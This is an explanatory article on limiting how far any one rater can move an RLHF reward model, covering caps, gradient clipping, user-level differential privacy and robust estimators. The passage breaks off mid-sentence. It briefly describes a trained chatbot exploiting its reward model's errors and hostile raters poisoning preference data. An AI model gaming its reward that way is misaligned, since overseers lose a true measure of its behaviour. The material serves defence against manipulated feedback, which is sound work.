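# Limiting how much any one rater can shape a learned reward

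## How raters' judgments become a reward, and how one rater can bend it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of their outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function that scores what the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to raise its score. But nobody knows how to write such a function for a task like giving good advice. In RLHF, people compare outputs, a program learns a reward function from their comparisons, and further training teaches the system to score higher on it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the modern form of the method to two 2011 papers on learning from preferences. Developers have since applied it to robots, games, image generators and, most visibly, chatbots.

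Raters, also called labelers, annotators or voters, are the people who make the comparisons, though sometimes a language model does the judging instead. The reward model is the function that a developer fits to these judgments. The usual method doesn't limit how far one rater can move that function. A cap is any rule that guarantees such a limit.

### From comparisons to a score

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a preference dataset usually consists of triples, each containing a prompt, the response a rater preferred, and the response the rater rejected. The triples don't identify the rater.

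To get from triples to numbers, developers most often assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians use to rank players from match results. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, a rater prefers A with probability

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Fitting means choosing the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the loss

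L(r) = − Σ log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)),

with one term for every comparison in the dataset. With only two responses the answer comes out by hand: if A won 60 comparisons and B won 40, the fitted gap is log(60/40), about 0.41. Only gaps mean anything here, since adding 10 to every score leaves every probability as it was.

For a chatbot, the reward model is a neural network, typically a language model with an extra output that gives a single number, so it can also score responses that no rater has seen. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot (the "policy") until it produces responses with high scores. This can magnify the reward model's errors, because the chatbot also learns to produce responses that are scored highly by mistake. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, for example, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic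 split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained chatbots against one of the two. The two models roughly agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher average scores than the other, so part of the apparent gain came from quirks in its half of the data.

The loss adds up a term for each label, without grouping labels by rater. At each small step of fitting, a comparison pushes on its own score gap in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), which is between 0 and 1. This limits how hard a single comparison can push, but a rater with 5,000 comparisons can push up to 5,000 times as hard as a rater with one.

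### The voting rule inside the loss

Raters often disagree. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, the training labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin flips. Bai and colleagues measured only about 63% agreement between their crowdworkers and Anthropic's researchers.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the pooled fit does with such disagreement. They treat the rater's identity as "hidden context": something that affects the label but never reaches the reward model. Suppose that the pairs come up uniformly at random and that the data are unlimited. Then, they prove, the fitted scores put the responses in the order of their Borda counts. The Borda count is an old voting rule, and in this setting it is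 the average probability that a response beats another one from the set A of all responses:

BC(a) = (1/|A|) Σ p(a, b), summed over all responses b.

A developer who minimises the usual loss has therefore chosen a voting rule, probably without meaning to. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) makes the same point about loss functions in general.

This isn't always bad. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the Borda order matches the order of average utility when the hidden differences between raters amount to the same kind of noise on every response. It goes wrong when a few people care a lot. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well-off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Mentioning the grant has the higher average utility, because the poorer students need it badly and the others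 lose little by reading about it, but it has the lower Borda count.

Voting theorists have also long known that people can gain under the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, and raters have the same incentive. Suppose five raters compare four answers in every possible pair. Three rank the answers A, B, C, D and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. Counting pairwise wins, A has 13 and B has 12. Now one of the two who favour B reports B, C, D, A instead, which puts A below two answers that all five raters think are worse. A drops to 11 wins and B keeps its 12, so B now ranks first. One rater in five has reversed the result while still truthfully reporting a preference for B over A.

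### Measuring one rater's influence

A rater's influence is how far the learned scores move when all of that rater's data disappear or change. The simplest way to measure it is to fit the scores twice, with and without the rater, and take the largest difference:

influence of rater i = max over items a of | r(a, all data) − r(a, data without i) |,

holding one item's score fixed so that the two fits are comparable. Take the 60–40 example again and suppose that a single person cast 30 of the 60 votes for A. Without that person the count is 30 to 40, the gap goes from +0.41 to −0.29, and B leads.

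Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, applied the same removal test to individual votes. Trying every subset of votes would take far too long, so they used a first-order approximation to estimate which votes mattered most, deleted those, and refitted exactly. On Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between the answers of two language models, deleting 0.003% of the votes, or one or two in a set of 50,000, changed which model came first. Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard, not a reward model, and the deleted votes may come from different people, but the likelihood is the same Bradley–Terry sum.

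They also found that the sensitivity depends on how close the scores are. This matters for caps because when two scores are nearly tied, one rater may still change which response ranks first, even if no rater can move any score by more than a small amount.

Refitting a large neural network once per rater takes so much compute that calculating exact influence is rarely practical for a real reward model. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) offers a less compute-intensive way to estimate how the training labels affect a reward model's performance on a small validation set.

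### Three ways to have too much influence

The simplest way for one rater to bend the reward is to supply many of the labels, and published figures suggest that a few raters often do. For *WebGPT* (2021), a question-answering system that browses the web, the top five of 56 contractors provided around 50% of the data (demonstrations and comparisons together), an average of about 10% each, when an equal share would be under 2%. When Bai and colleagues vetted their crowdworkers, they found that roughly 20 people accounted for about 80% of the data. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) had more than 13,000 volunteers, but a small number of "power users" still made a significant proportion of the contributions. The project awarded points and leaderboard places for completed tasks, which probably encouraged this. Open rating systems outside AI training look similar. *Hyperactive Minority Alters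 the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) reports that 20% of users supply about 80% of all ratings in X's crowd-sourced fact-checking system.

Other datasets spread the work more evenly among raters. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) drew on 3,603 annotators, who completed a median of 26 conversations each, though the busiest completed 249. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, built to capture disagreement across cultures, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked every participant for six conversations, and 1,500 people produced 8,011. A quota like that in effect caps each rater's influence before the reward is fitted. The drawback is that prolific raters may be prolific because they are good. Bai and colleagues concentrated their vetting on the busiest workers and kept working with those whose dialogues they judged best.

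A rater can also bend the reward by exaggerating. Suppose four people rate an item 1, 2, 2 and 3, so that the mean and the median are both 2. If a fifth person enters 100, the mean jumps to 21.6. The median, which is the middle value when the ratings are sorted, stays at 2, and would still be 2 if the fifth person had entered a million. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone whether this person is exaggerating or really does care fifty times as much as the others.

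Plain comparisons seem to prevent a rater from gaining influence through extreme scores, because the rater can only choose A or B. Some developers take extra steps to prevent such influence. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers express how strongly they preferred a response, but dropped the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally. The *WebGPT* team merged "much better" with "better" before training. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) keeps preference strengths but guards against outliers by averaging only the three most similar annotations for each task.

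But a rater can exaggerate with binary choices too, by being too consistent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, someone who slightly prefers A should still choose B fairly often. If the reward gap between them is 0.2, the rater should pick A about 55% of the time. A rater who picks A 95% of the time instead makes the gap look like 2.9. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models misreporting this way, with raters who draw their choices from a false reward function.

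The third route requires no effort from the rater. If only one person has rated an item, that rating is both the mean and the median. This is the normal case in preference data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) usually collected one label per comparison so that it could cover more comparisons, even though taking the majority of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model makes the problem worse. When a response has won its only comparison, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two scores grows, so the response has no finite best score unless a penalty on large scores is added. Neural reward models reduce this effect somewhat because similar responses share parameters, but that sharing also means the lone rater's label shifts the scores of responses that rater never saw.

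### Careless, strategic, Byzantine and coordinated raters

Which cap makes sense depends on the kind of rater it has to restrain. A careless rater isn't trying to push the reward in any particular direction. *Users as Annotators* (2025) contrasts attentive users with casual ones, who might choose between two models with equal probability. Such random labels mostly shrink the gaps between rewards. Adding 100 coin-flip labels to the 60–40 example changes the expected count to 110 to 90, which halves the fitted gap to 0.2.

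The evidence for the obvious remedy, finding and removing bad raters, is weaker than one might expect. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that inconsistency varies continuously across annotators, with no separate cluster of bad ones to remove. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that leaving out workers with poorer agreement did not help the reward model. Caps seem to have an advantage here because they apply to everyone, so nobody has to decide who the bad raters are.

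 Put more plainly, a cap has an advantage over a filter here, because it requires no verdict on any individual.

A strategic rater misreports only when this brings the outcome closer to what they want, as the Borda voter who buried A did. Kleine Buening and colleagues distinguish this from plain data corruption, and prove that under one existing RLHF method a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the resulting policy almost arbitrarily bad. Strategic raters are at least predictable, because they have no reason to misreport under a rule where misreporting never gets them a better outcome.

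Byzantine raters may report anything, may know the algorithm, and may collude, so a guarantee against them has to hold for the worst data they could submit. One hostile person may be enough to do harm. In 2025, *LLM Hypnosis* reported that a single ordinary user's feedback can lastingly change a model's behaviour for everyone.

A coordinated group is several raters following a common plan, or one person using several accounts (Sybil accounts). Caps on individual accounts add up across the group. If each account can move a score by at most 0.1, fifty accounts can move it by as much as 5. Coordination can be hard to rule out even in a well-run project, and *OpenAssistant Conversations* acknowledges that some users might have entered data by automated means. A coordinated group can also be honest. Many members of a community may sincerely rate the same few items, and their ratings can leave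 the same pattern in the data as one person with fifty accounts.

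## Limits on each rater's labels and gradients, and added noise

The simplest method is to limit how many labels each rater can contribute. A developer can do this during collection, as the PRISM team did by asking each participant for six conversations, or afterwards, by keeping at most m labels from each rater.

A gentler option is to keep every label but change its weight. Under equal weighting, the developer divides each rater's part of the loss by that rater's number of labels, so someone with 900 comparisons counts as much as someone with five. As a compromise, the developer can let a rater's total weight grow with the number of labels only until that number reaches m.

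Gradient clipping limits a rater's influence while the developer fits the reward model. A comparison's gradient is the push it gives the model's parameters at one step. The developer adds up the gradients of all of one rater's comparisons and, if the sum is longer than a threshold C, shrinks it to length C without changing its direction. The sum soon exceeds C if the rater's gradients all point the same way, but may never exceed it if they point in many directions.

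All of these rules require a record of who gave which label, and preference datasets often lack one. *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy* (2024) notes that to limit each person's contribution, a data holder has to keep identifiers it could otherwise delete and work out which ones belong to the same person.

### How far one rater can move the fit

If the reward is linear, a short calculation gives a firm upper limit on one rater's influence for both ceilings and weights. A linear reward has the form r(a) = θ·φ(a), where φ(a) is a fixed list of numbers describing response a and θ is the list of coefficients to learn. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) describes how to get such a model from a neural network by removing the last layer of a pretrained language model, using the output of the remaining layers as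 φ, and learning only a new last layer.

Write x = φ(A) − φ(B) for a comparison in which the rater preferred A, and let R be the greatest length that x can have. The comparison's gradient is −(1 − σ(θ·x))·x. The factor in brackets is at most 1, so the gradient is never longer than R. The developer minimises the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights:

F(θ) = − Σ log σ(θ·x) + (λ/2)‖θ‖²,

A rater with n_i comparisons contributes at most n_i·R to the slope of F at any point.

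The rest of the argument uses a property called strong convexity. F is shaped like a bowl, and because of the penalty its slope at distance d from the bottom is at least λd. Now remove the rater. At the old bottom the slope used to be zero, and it is now at most n_i·R, since the rater's labels contributed no more than that. If the new bottom is at distance d from the old one, the slope there is also at least λd. So λd can't exceed n_i·R, which gives

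‖θ(all data) − θ(without i)‖ ≤ n_i·R/λ.

*Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* (2009) proves the general form of this step. The gap between any two scores then moves by at most n_i·R²/λ. With a limit of m labels per rater, no rater can move θ by more than m·R/λ. The same bound holds if the rater reverses every label instead of withdrawing them, because reversing a label changes its gradient by exactly x. A rater who can also choose which responses to compare could move θ by up to twice as much.

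The limit is a worst case and is usually loose. In the earlier example, A had 60 votes and B had 40, and one person cast 30 of the votes for A. With R = 1 and λ = 10, the fitted gap is 0.29 with that person's votes and −0.18 without them, a change of 0.47, while the formula allows 3. Much of the difference arises because the other 70 votes also constrain the gap, which the formula doesn't account for. The penalty also reduces the lead of the response that has won its only comparison from infinity to 0.05.

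A larger λ tightens the limit for everyone, but it also pulls every score towards zero, including those that all raters agree on. In this example the penalty has already cut the gap from 0.41 to 0.29.

Weighting raters equally gives them all the same limit, but raises it for those who gave fewer labels than average. Suppose one rater gives 900 labels and twenty others give 5 each. If every label has the same weight, the limit is 900·R/λ for the first rater and 5·R/λ for each of the others. If the developer instead weights the 21 raters equally and keeps the total weight at 1,000, each rater's limit is about 48·R/λ. This lowers the first rater's limit by a factor of about 19 and raises the others' almost tenfold.

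None of this applies to a reward model in which every layer is trained. Its loss has many local minima, and a small change early in training can lead the fit to a different one. Clipping still limits each step. If the step averages the gradients of n raters and has step size η, one rater can shift it by at most ηC/n. But later gradients depend on the parameters left by earlier steps, so the differences can compound.

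### What a cap costs in precision

A cap gives some labels less weight. Whether this makes the estimate less precise depends on how much raters differ from one another.

Suppose we want to estimate the average opinion on a single quantity. Raters' opinions vary around that average with variance τ², and each label adds independent noise with variance σ² (σ here is not the logistic function). The mean of n_i labels from rater i has variance τ² + σ²/n_i, so more labels from the same rater shrink only the second term.

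Apply this to the rater with 900 labels and the twenty with 5 each. Pooling by label gives the busy rater 90% of the weight, and the variance of the estimate is

0.81τ² + 0.001σ².

With equal weight per rater it is

0.048τ² + 0.009σ².

If all raters agree perfectly (τ² = 0), equal weighting is about nine times worse. Its efficiency, or precision relative to the best possible estimator, is only 11%. If raters differ as much as single labels do (τ² = σ²), equal weighting is about fourteen times better. It becomes the better choice at a surprisingly low level of disagreement, once τ² exceeds about 1% of σ².

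A rater's weight should grow with the number of labels at first, then level off at the equivalent of σ²/τ² labels, the ratio of the two variances. In *Mean Estimation with User-level Privacy under Data Heterogeneity*, Cummings, Feldman and colleagues (2023) find that, for yes-or-no data, the best estimator behaves as if it used only a limited number of answers from each person, with a limit inversely proportional to the variance between people. There is therefore a statistical reason to cap each rater's influence even when manipulation is not a concern.

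When τ² is 1% of σ², a rater's weight should level off at 100 labels. The table, in units of σ², compares a cap of 100 labels per rater with pooling and equal weighting.

| Variance of the estimate | τ² = 0 | τ² = 0.01σ² | τ² = σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled by label | 0.0010 | 0.0091 | 0.81 |
| Equal weight per rater | 0.0091 | 0.0095 | 0.057 |
| Weight capped at 100 labels | 0.0028 | 0.0054 | 0.27 |

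The last row assumes that the developer keeps all 900 labels and weights them to count as 100. Deleting 800 of them would raise the middle column from 0.0054 to 0.0076, because the busy rater's mean would be noisier. When the labels already exist, reducing their weight seems better than deleting them.

Developers rarely know τ². According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the method's statistics, the standard preference model implicitly assumes that all annotators share one preference mechanism. That amounts to setting τ² to zero, the only case in which pooling by label is best. Developers can't estimate τ² from agreement rates between raters alone, since two people may disagree because they hold different views or because both choose noisily. Repeated labels from the same person would help separate these causes.

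Raters may also be correlated with each other, which a cap on each individual doesn't address. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, consider raters who work in groups of 200 under shared conditions. If the correlation within a group were 0.1, 1,000 raters would be equivalent to only about 48 independent ones. The 0.1 is illustrative, and they note that nobody has directly measured this correlation among RLHF annotators.

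The variance formulas also assume that how much a person contributes is unrelated to what that person thinks, an assumption Cummings and colleagues make explicitly. If raters who contribute more have systematically different opinions, or are better at the job, then changing the weights changes what the developer is estimating as well as the precision of the estimate.

### Adding noise: differential privacy for a whole rater

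Researchers in another field have studied limits on individual influence for a different reason. If one person's data can visibly change a model, then the model can reveal something about that person. Differential privacy is a guarantee against this, and in the version that matters here it covers everything a rater contributed. A randomised training procedure M has (ε, δ) user-level differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one rater's data, and any set S of possible results,

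P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

Differential privacy limits how much one rater can change the probability of any result, rather than how much they can change the scores. With ε = 0.1, one rater can make any result at most about 11% more likely, apart from a small allowance δ. With ε = 3 the factor is 20, and with ε = 8 it is about 3,000, so a result that had a one-in-3,000 chance without the rater could become nearly certain. People who work on privacy often accept such values, but they are very weak as formal limits on influence.

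For a linear reward, the bound n_i·R/λ leads to a differential privacy guarantee. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization* adds random noise to the fitted weights to hide any one person's effect on them. The noise is proportional to the furthest one person could have moved the weights, divided by ε. Adding noise similarly gives privacy for any rule with Lipschitz resilience, meaning that removing one rater changes every score by at most a fixed L.

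For neural networks, developers add the noise during training. Chua, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Privacy Unit!*, set out the standard algorithm, user-wise DP-SGD. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Draw a random batch of n users.
2. For each user, sample some of that user's records and average their gradients.
3. Shrink any average longer than C to length C.
4. Add up the results, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation zC to every coordinate, and divide by n.
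5. Update the model with the noisy average.

With C = 1, z = 1 and a batch of 50, any one user can shift the average update by at most 1/50, or 0.02, and the noise in each coordinate also has a standard deviation of 0.02. A separate calculation finds the z that keeps the whole run within the chosen ε and δ. The method dates to *Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (2017), and *DP-LAC* (2026) still describes its basic form as the de facto algorithm for private training on data that stay on users' devices.

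A developer who only wants to limit influence could stop after step 3, since clipping alone limits each rater's effect on a training step and the noise makes the model worse. But the noise also makes it possible to guarantee a limit on each rater's influence over the finished model. With noise added, no single training step depends much on any one rater, and known rules determine how these small dependences add up over thousands of steps. The argument does not rely on the bowl shape, so it also covers neural networks in which every layer is trained.

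Chua and colleagues measured how this affects a small language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on the Enron emails. The median sender wrote 2 of the training records and the busiest wrote 5,049. They scored the models by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. With no noise, a ceiling of 10 records per sender gave a perplexity of 19.5 and a ceiling of 2 gave 23.0. Private training with the ceiling of 10 gave 28.5 at ε = 8 and 35.2 at ε = 1. In this test, private training raised perplexity considerably more than tightening the ceiling from 10 to 2 did. The best ceiling also depended on ε. At ε = 1, a ceiling of 5 did better than 2 or 10, because more records per sender meant more varied data but also more noise.

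*Bounding User Contributions for User-Level Differentially Private Mean Estimation* (2025) derives the combination of clipping values and limiting how many each user contributes that gives a private average the smallest worst-case error. The derivation requires no assumptions about how the data are distributed.

### Why protecting labels does not protect raters

Much of the work on private RLHF protects single labels. Chowdhury and colleagues use a definition in which the datasets D and D′ differ in one label, so a person who gave fifty labels counts as fifty separate entries. Randomised response, a survey technique from 1965, is one way to meet this definition. It keeps each label with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and flips it otherwise, so at ε = 1 about 73% of labels are unchanged. Chowdhury and colleagues designed a loss that corrects for the flips on average.

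If a procedure guarantees ε for each label, a rater with k labels gets a guarantee of only kε. With ε = 1 and fifty labels, the rater's guarantee is 50, which in practice is no protection. The raters who contribute the most labels, and so have the most influence, get the weakest guarantee. Similarly, if a procedure protects each rater at ε, a group of g raters acting together has a guarantee of only gε, and the allowance δ grows even faster.

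The obvious repair, protecting each label more strongly at ε/m for raters who give m labels, works badly, as *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) shows. With ε = 3 and fifty labels per rater, each label is left unchanged with probability 51.5%, barely better than a coin flip. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (Wu, Thareja and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the loss. Randomised response reduces n labels to an effective ((e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1))²·n, where ε is the value applied to each label. By that formula, 90,000 labels from 1,800 raters who give fifty each carry as much information as about 81 clean labels. One label from each of the same raters would be worth about 1,475, so collecting more labels per rater makes the result worse.

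### User-level privacy in RLHF

Zhang and colleagues propose a method, AUP-RLHF, whose error falls as each rater gives more labels. At every step it averages each rater's gradients and checks whether most of the averages in the batch are close together. If they aren't, training halts. If they are, the algorithm drops any rater whose average is close to fewer than half of the batch, keeps those close to at least two thirds, and keeps those in between with a probability that rises with the number of averages close to theirs. It then averages the remaining gradients and adds noise. Dropping outliers resembles the robust rules for combining gradients that engineers use against Byzantine participants, but its purpose here is to reduce the noise needed. Less noise is enough because the remaining gradients lie close together, so replacing one rater can't move their average far.

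In theory, the error that privacy causes shrinks as 1/√m with m labels per rater, whereas under randomised response it grows as √m. This result assumes that every rater chooses according to the same underlying reward, the τ² = 0 case. If raters hold different opinions, each rater's average gradient converges to a value that reflects their own opinion as they add labels, so the averages stop getting closer together. Chua and colleagues tested an earlier algorithm built on the same idea. It reduced the noise only when gradients lay within about a tenth of the clipping threshold of one another, but in their email and book-summary data the distance was about equal to the threshold. They did not test preference data, which may behave better.

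Zhang and colleagues tested AUP-RLHF on two tasks: writing positive film reviews, with 2,500 raters giving 10 labels each, and summarising Reddit posts, with 1,800 raters giving 50 each. They used two language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B, set ε to 3 or 8, and trained only the last layer of the reward model. AUP-RLHF did better than randomised response, user-wise DP-SGD and a ceiling combined with record-level privacy. For the summaries, GPT-4 judged whether the trained model beat the starting model. At ε = 3, every private method won less than half of the time, so training on the private reward made the summaries worse. At ε = 8, AUP-RLHF won 63% of the time with Gemma-2-2B, up from 39% at ε = 3.

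They also calculated how much noise AUP-RLHF and user-wise DP-SGD add on the summarisation data:

| Noise added | AUP-RLHF, 5 labels per rater | AUP-RLHF, 50 labels per rater | User-wise DP-SGD, 5 labels | User-wise DP-SGD, 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 1 | 0.366 | 2.429 | 1.101 | 2.402 |
| ε = 3 | 0.139 | 0.461 | 0.726 | 1.182 |
| ε = 8 | 0.086 | 0.189 | 0.531 | 0.750 |

The total number of labels is fixed, so more labels per rater means fewer raters and more noise. This gives a developer with a fixed labelling budget a reason to hire many raters and ask each for a few labels. The advantage of AUP-RLHF disappears at ε = 1 and fifty labels per rater. The experiments also gave every rater the same number of labels, so they don't test the case where a cap matters most, when a few people supply most of the data.

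Cho and Sun (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling*, add noise only while fitting the reward model. Using a private reward model afterwards doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, so they use it to rerank responses from the original language model instead of adding noise to that model too. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, this method outperformed earlier private methods at every ε they tried. But their guarantee covers only one record, consisting of a prompt, two responses and a label. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) covers even less, only a single flipped preference. Under either guarantee, 5,000 comparisons from one rater count as 5,000 separate entries.

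## Medians, trimmed means and bounded losses

Robust statistics is the study of estimates that stay roughly right when some of the data are wrong. It limits the influence of bad data without adding noise, and it predates research on privacy. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, surveyed the field when it was little more than a decade old. From reports on engineering, medical and seismological data, Hampel concluded that 5–10% of the values in a dataset are usually wrong, through slips such as misplaced decimal points and copying errors. Statisticians had long discarded values that looked odd. The new theory let them measure how much protection an estimator provides and how much accuracy it sacrifices in exchange.

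### Influence function, breakdown point and efficiency

Let T be an estimate, such as the mean, and F the distribution of the ratings. The influence function describes what happens when a small share ε of extra ratings arrives, all with the same value x:

IF(x) = limit, as ε → 0, of [T((1 − ε)F + ε·δₓ) − T(F)] / ε,

where δₓ is a distribution with all its weight on x. *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974) treats this as essentially the first derivative of the estimate. Adding one rating of x to n others moves the estimate by about IF(x)/n.

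The mean's influence function, IF(x), is the distance from x to the mean, which has no upper limit. The median's influence function depends only on whether x lies above or below the median, and is +1.25s or −1.25s if the ratings are normally distributed with standard deviation s. Adding one rating to 200 therefore shifts the median by about 0.006s, whether that rating is slightly too high or absurdly high. With only a few ratings, this approximation fails and one person can still move the median a long way. Lipschitz-bounded aggregation addresses this problem.

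The influence function describes how a tiny amount of bad data affects an estimate, while the breakdown point is the smallest share of bad data that can move the estimate arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005), in *Breakdown and Groups*, trace the idea of a breakdown point to Hampel's 1968 dissertation. The mean has a breakdown point of zero, since a single value can move it any distance, and the median has one of 50%. But an estimate can shift considerably below its breakdown point. If huge values make up 10% of otherwise normally distributed ratings, the median rises by 0.14 standard deviations of the normal ratings, and if they make up 40%, it rises by 0.97.

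The median's protection comes with lower efficiency, meaning lower precision relative to the best possible estimator. With clean, normal data, that estimator is the mean, whose variance is s²/n. The median's variance is about πs²/(2n), so its efficiency is 2/π, or 64%. A developer who uses the median needs about 157 raters to match the precision of the mean of 100.

That comparison favours the mean because it assumes normal data, and real data are rarely exactly normal. Hampel describes a calculation by the statistician John Tukey in which 10% of the values have three times the usual spread. Such data look ordinary, but the mean's efficiency drops to about 70% and its advantage over the median disappears.

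### From the mean to the geometric median

The trimmed mean is one of several estimators that lie between the mean and the median. To compute it, the developer sorts the ratings, discards a share α at each end and averages the rest. Its breakdown point is α.

Another approach starts from the fact that the mean is the value t that minimises the sum of squared distances (x − t)², while the median minimises the sum of plain distances |x − t|. In 1964 Peter Huber combined the two. With u = x − t, Huber's loss is

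ρ(u) = u²/2 if |u| ≤ k, and k|u| − k²/2 otherwise.

In Huber's estimator, a rating's pull on the estimate grows in proportion to its distance from the estimate, as with the mean, up to a distance k. Beyond k the pull stays constant, as with the median. If k is 1.345 standard deviations, the estimator keeps 95% of the mean's precision on normal data.

The geometric median generalises the ordinary median to raters who give several scores at once, say for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. Each rater's scores form a point xᵢ, and the geometric median is the point z that minimises the sum of the distances ‖z − xᵢ‖. Every rater pulls z towards their own point with the same strength, however far away that point is.

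| Estimator | Breakdown point | Efficiency with normal noise |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean, 10% at each end | 10% | 94% |
| Trimmed mean, 20% at each end | 20% | 87% |
| Huber, k = 1.345 | 50% | 95% |
| Median | 50% | 64% |
| Geometric median | 50% | 64% with one score, 79% with two, 91% with five |

(The figure for Huber's estimator assumes a robust estimate of the standard deviation, and the last row assumes independent scores with equal noise.)

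Huber's estimator looks better than the median throughout the table, but the median moves less when many of the ratings are bad. When huge values make up 40% of the ratings, Huber's estimator moves by 1.25s and the median by 0.97s. Using the median also changes what raters can gain by misreporting.

Hampel analyzes a small medical dataset that many textbooks had presented as normally distributed. Ten patients each took two sleeping drugs. The difference in extra sleep between the drugs was between 0 and 2.4 for nine patients and 4.6 for the tenth. The mean difference is 1.58, the 10% trimmed mean is 1.40, a version of Huber's estimator gives 1.38, and the median is 1.30. The tenth patient accounts for most of the gap between the mean and the other three estimates.

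Dropping the 4.6 altogether gives a mean of 1.24. Hampel preferred an estimator in which a value's pull grows with its distance from the estimate, levels off and then falls smoothly back to zero. In a large simulation study at Princeton, these "redescending" estimators did better than Huber's when the data contained very distant outliers.

Hampel also warned that robust methods don't suit every problem. If people really do differ a lot and the goal is their average, the extreme values belong in the calculation. Hampel's example was income, and strength of preference may be another. In the earlier example of the college-admissions chatbot, a median would discount the poorer students' large stake in hearing about the Pell Grant.

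### Bounded losses for comparisons

In comparison data, an outlier is a label that contradicts a large score gap. The usual Bradley–Terry loss already limits the influence of such a label, much as Huber's loss would. Its gradient with respect to the gap has size 1 − σ(gap), which stays below 1, where the gap is the preferred item's score minus the other's. Researchers who want more robustness have to lower this limit, make the gradient shrink back toward zero as the contradiction grows, or discard labels.

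Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, took an early step in this direction with a method called R3M. It gives every label i its own outlier term δᵢ, which can explain away a choice that the rewards make unlikely. The loss for one label is

−log σ(gap + δᵢ) + λ|δᵢ|.

The second part is an ℓ1 penalty, which is proportional to the size of δᵢ and keeps most of the outlier terms at exactly zero. For a given gap, the best δᵢ is log(1/λ − 1) − gap, or zero if that is negative. When δᵢ takes this value, a label's pull is the smaller of 1 − σ(gap) and λ. With λ = 0.3, a label that contradicts a gap of 3 has a pull of 0.3 instead of 0.95.

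Bukharin and colleagues prove that the squared error of the learned rewards is at most a constant times (s + p)/n, where s is the number of bad labels, p the number of rewards to learn and n the number of labels. The bad labels therefore add little error if s is no larger than p. But in the theorem they set the penalty to the equivalent of λ = 1. At that value every δᵢ is zero and R3M is the same as the ordinary fit, so the theorem doesn't show that the outlier terms help.

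The evidence that these methods help comes from experiments. In three simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues generated labels from the true reward and corrupted them in three ways at three rates, with ten runs each. R3M did better than the ordinary loss in all but one of the 27 settings, though the results varied a lot between runs. On the "Ant" task with moderate random noise, for example, the robot reached 85% of the return from training on the true reward with R3M, and 67% with the ordinary loss. The exception was the "HalfCheetah" task with about 6% of the labels flipped, all on the clearest comparisons, where the robot reached 90% with R3M and 94% without. When a quarter of the labels were flipped the same way, it reached only 21% with R3M and 9% without.

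They also tried R3M with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. In DPO, the reward of a response depends on how much more likely the trained model is to produce it than the starting model was. With Llama-2 7B, the original human labels and Claude 3 as the judge, R3M raised the win rate against the starting model from 59.9% to 64.1% on dialogue and from 57.7% to 62.1% on summaries. Filtering out doubtful labels and training again did about as well on summaries (62.6%), but it took twice as much computation and did worse on dialogue.

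### Trimming the likelihood

*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2026) assumes a stronger adversary, who sees all N comparisons and can change up to εN of them in any way, including the label and the behaviour shown to the rater. This is a version of Huber's ε-contamination model, in which a share ε of the data can be anything.

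Their remedy resembles a trimmed mean. It looks for the reward parameters that make the best-fitting share 1 − ε of the comparisons as probable as possible. Searching through every subset would take too long, so the algorithm alternates:

1. Fit the reward to the comparisons currently kept.
2. Keep the (1 − ε)N comparisons that this reward makes most probable.
3. Stop when the fit barely improves.

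Before this, the algorithm rescales and filters the comparisons' features, because an attacker who can change them could otherwise give a few comparisons enormous leverage. Hampel had raised the same point about regression, where limiting how far off a value can be isn't enough if its position also gives it unusual weight.

The guarantee concerns the final policy, and limits how far its reward falls short of that of the policy it is compared with. The limit depends on how well the data cover the possible behaviours:

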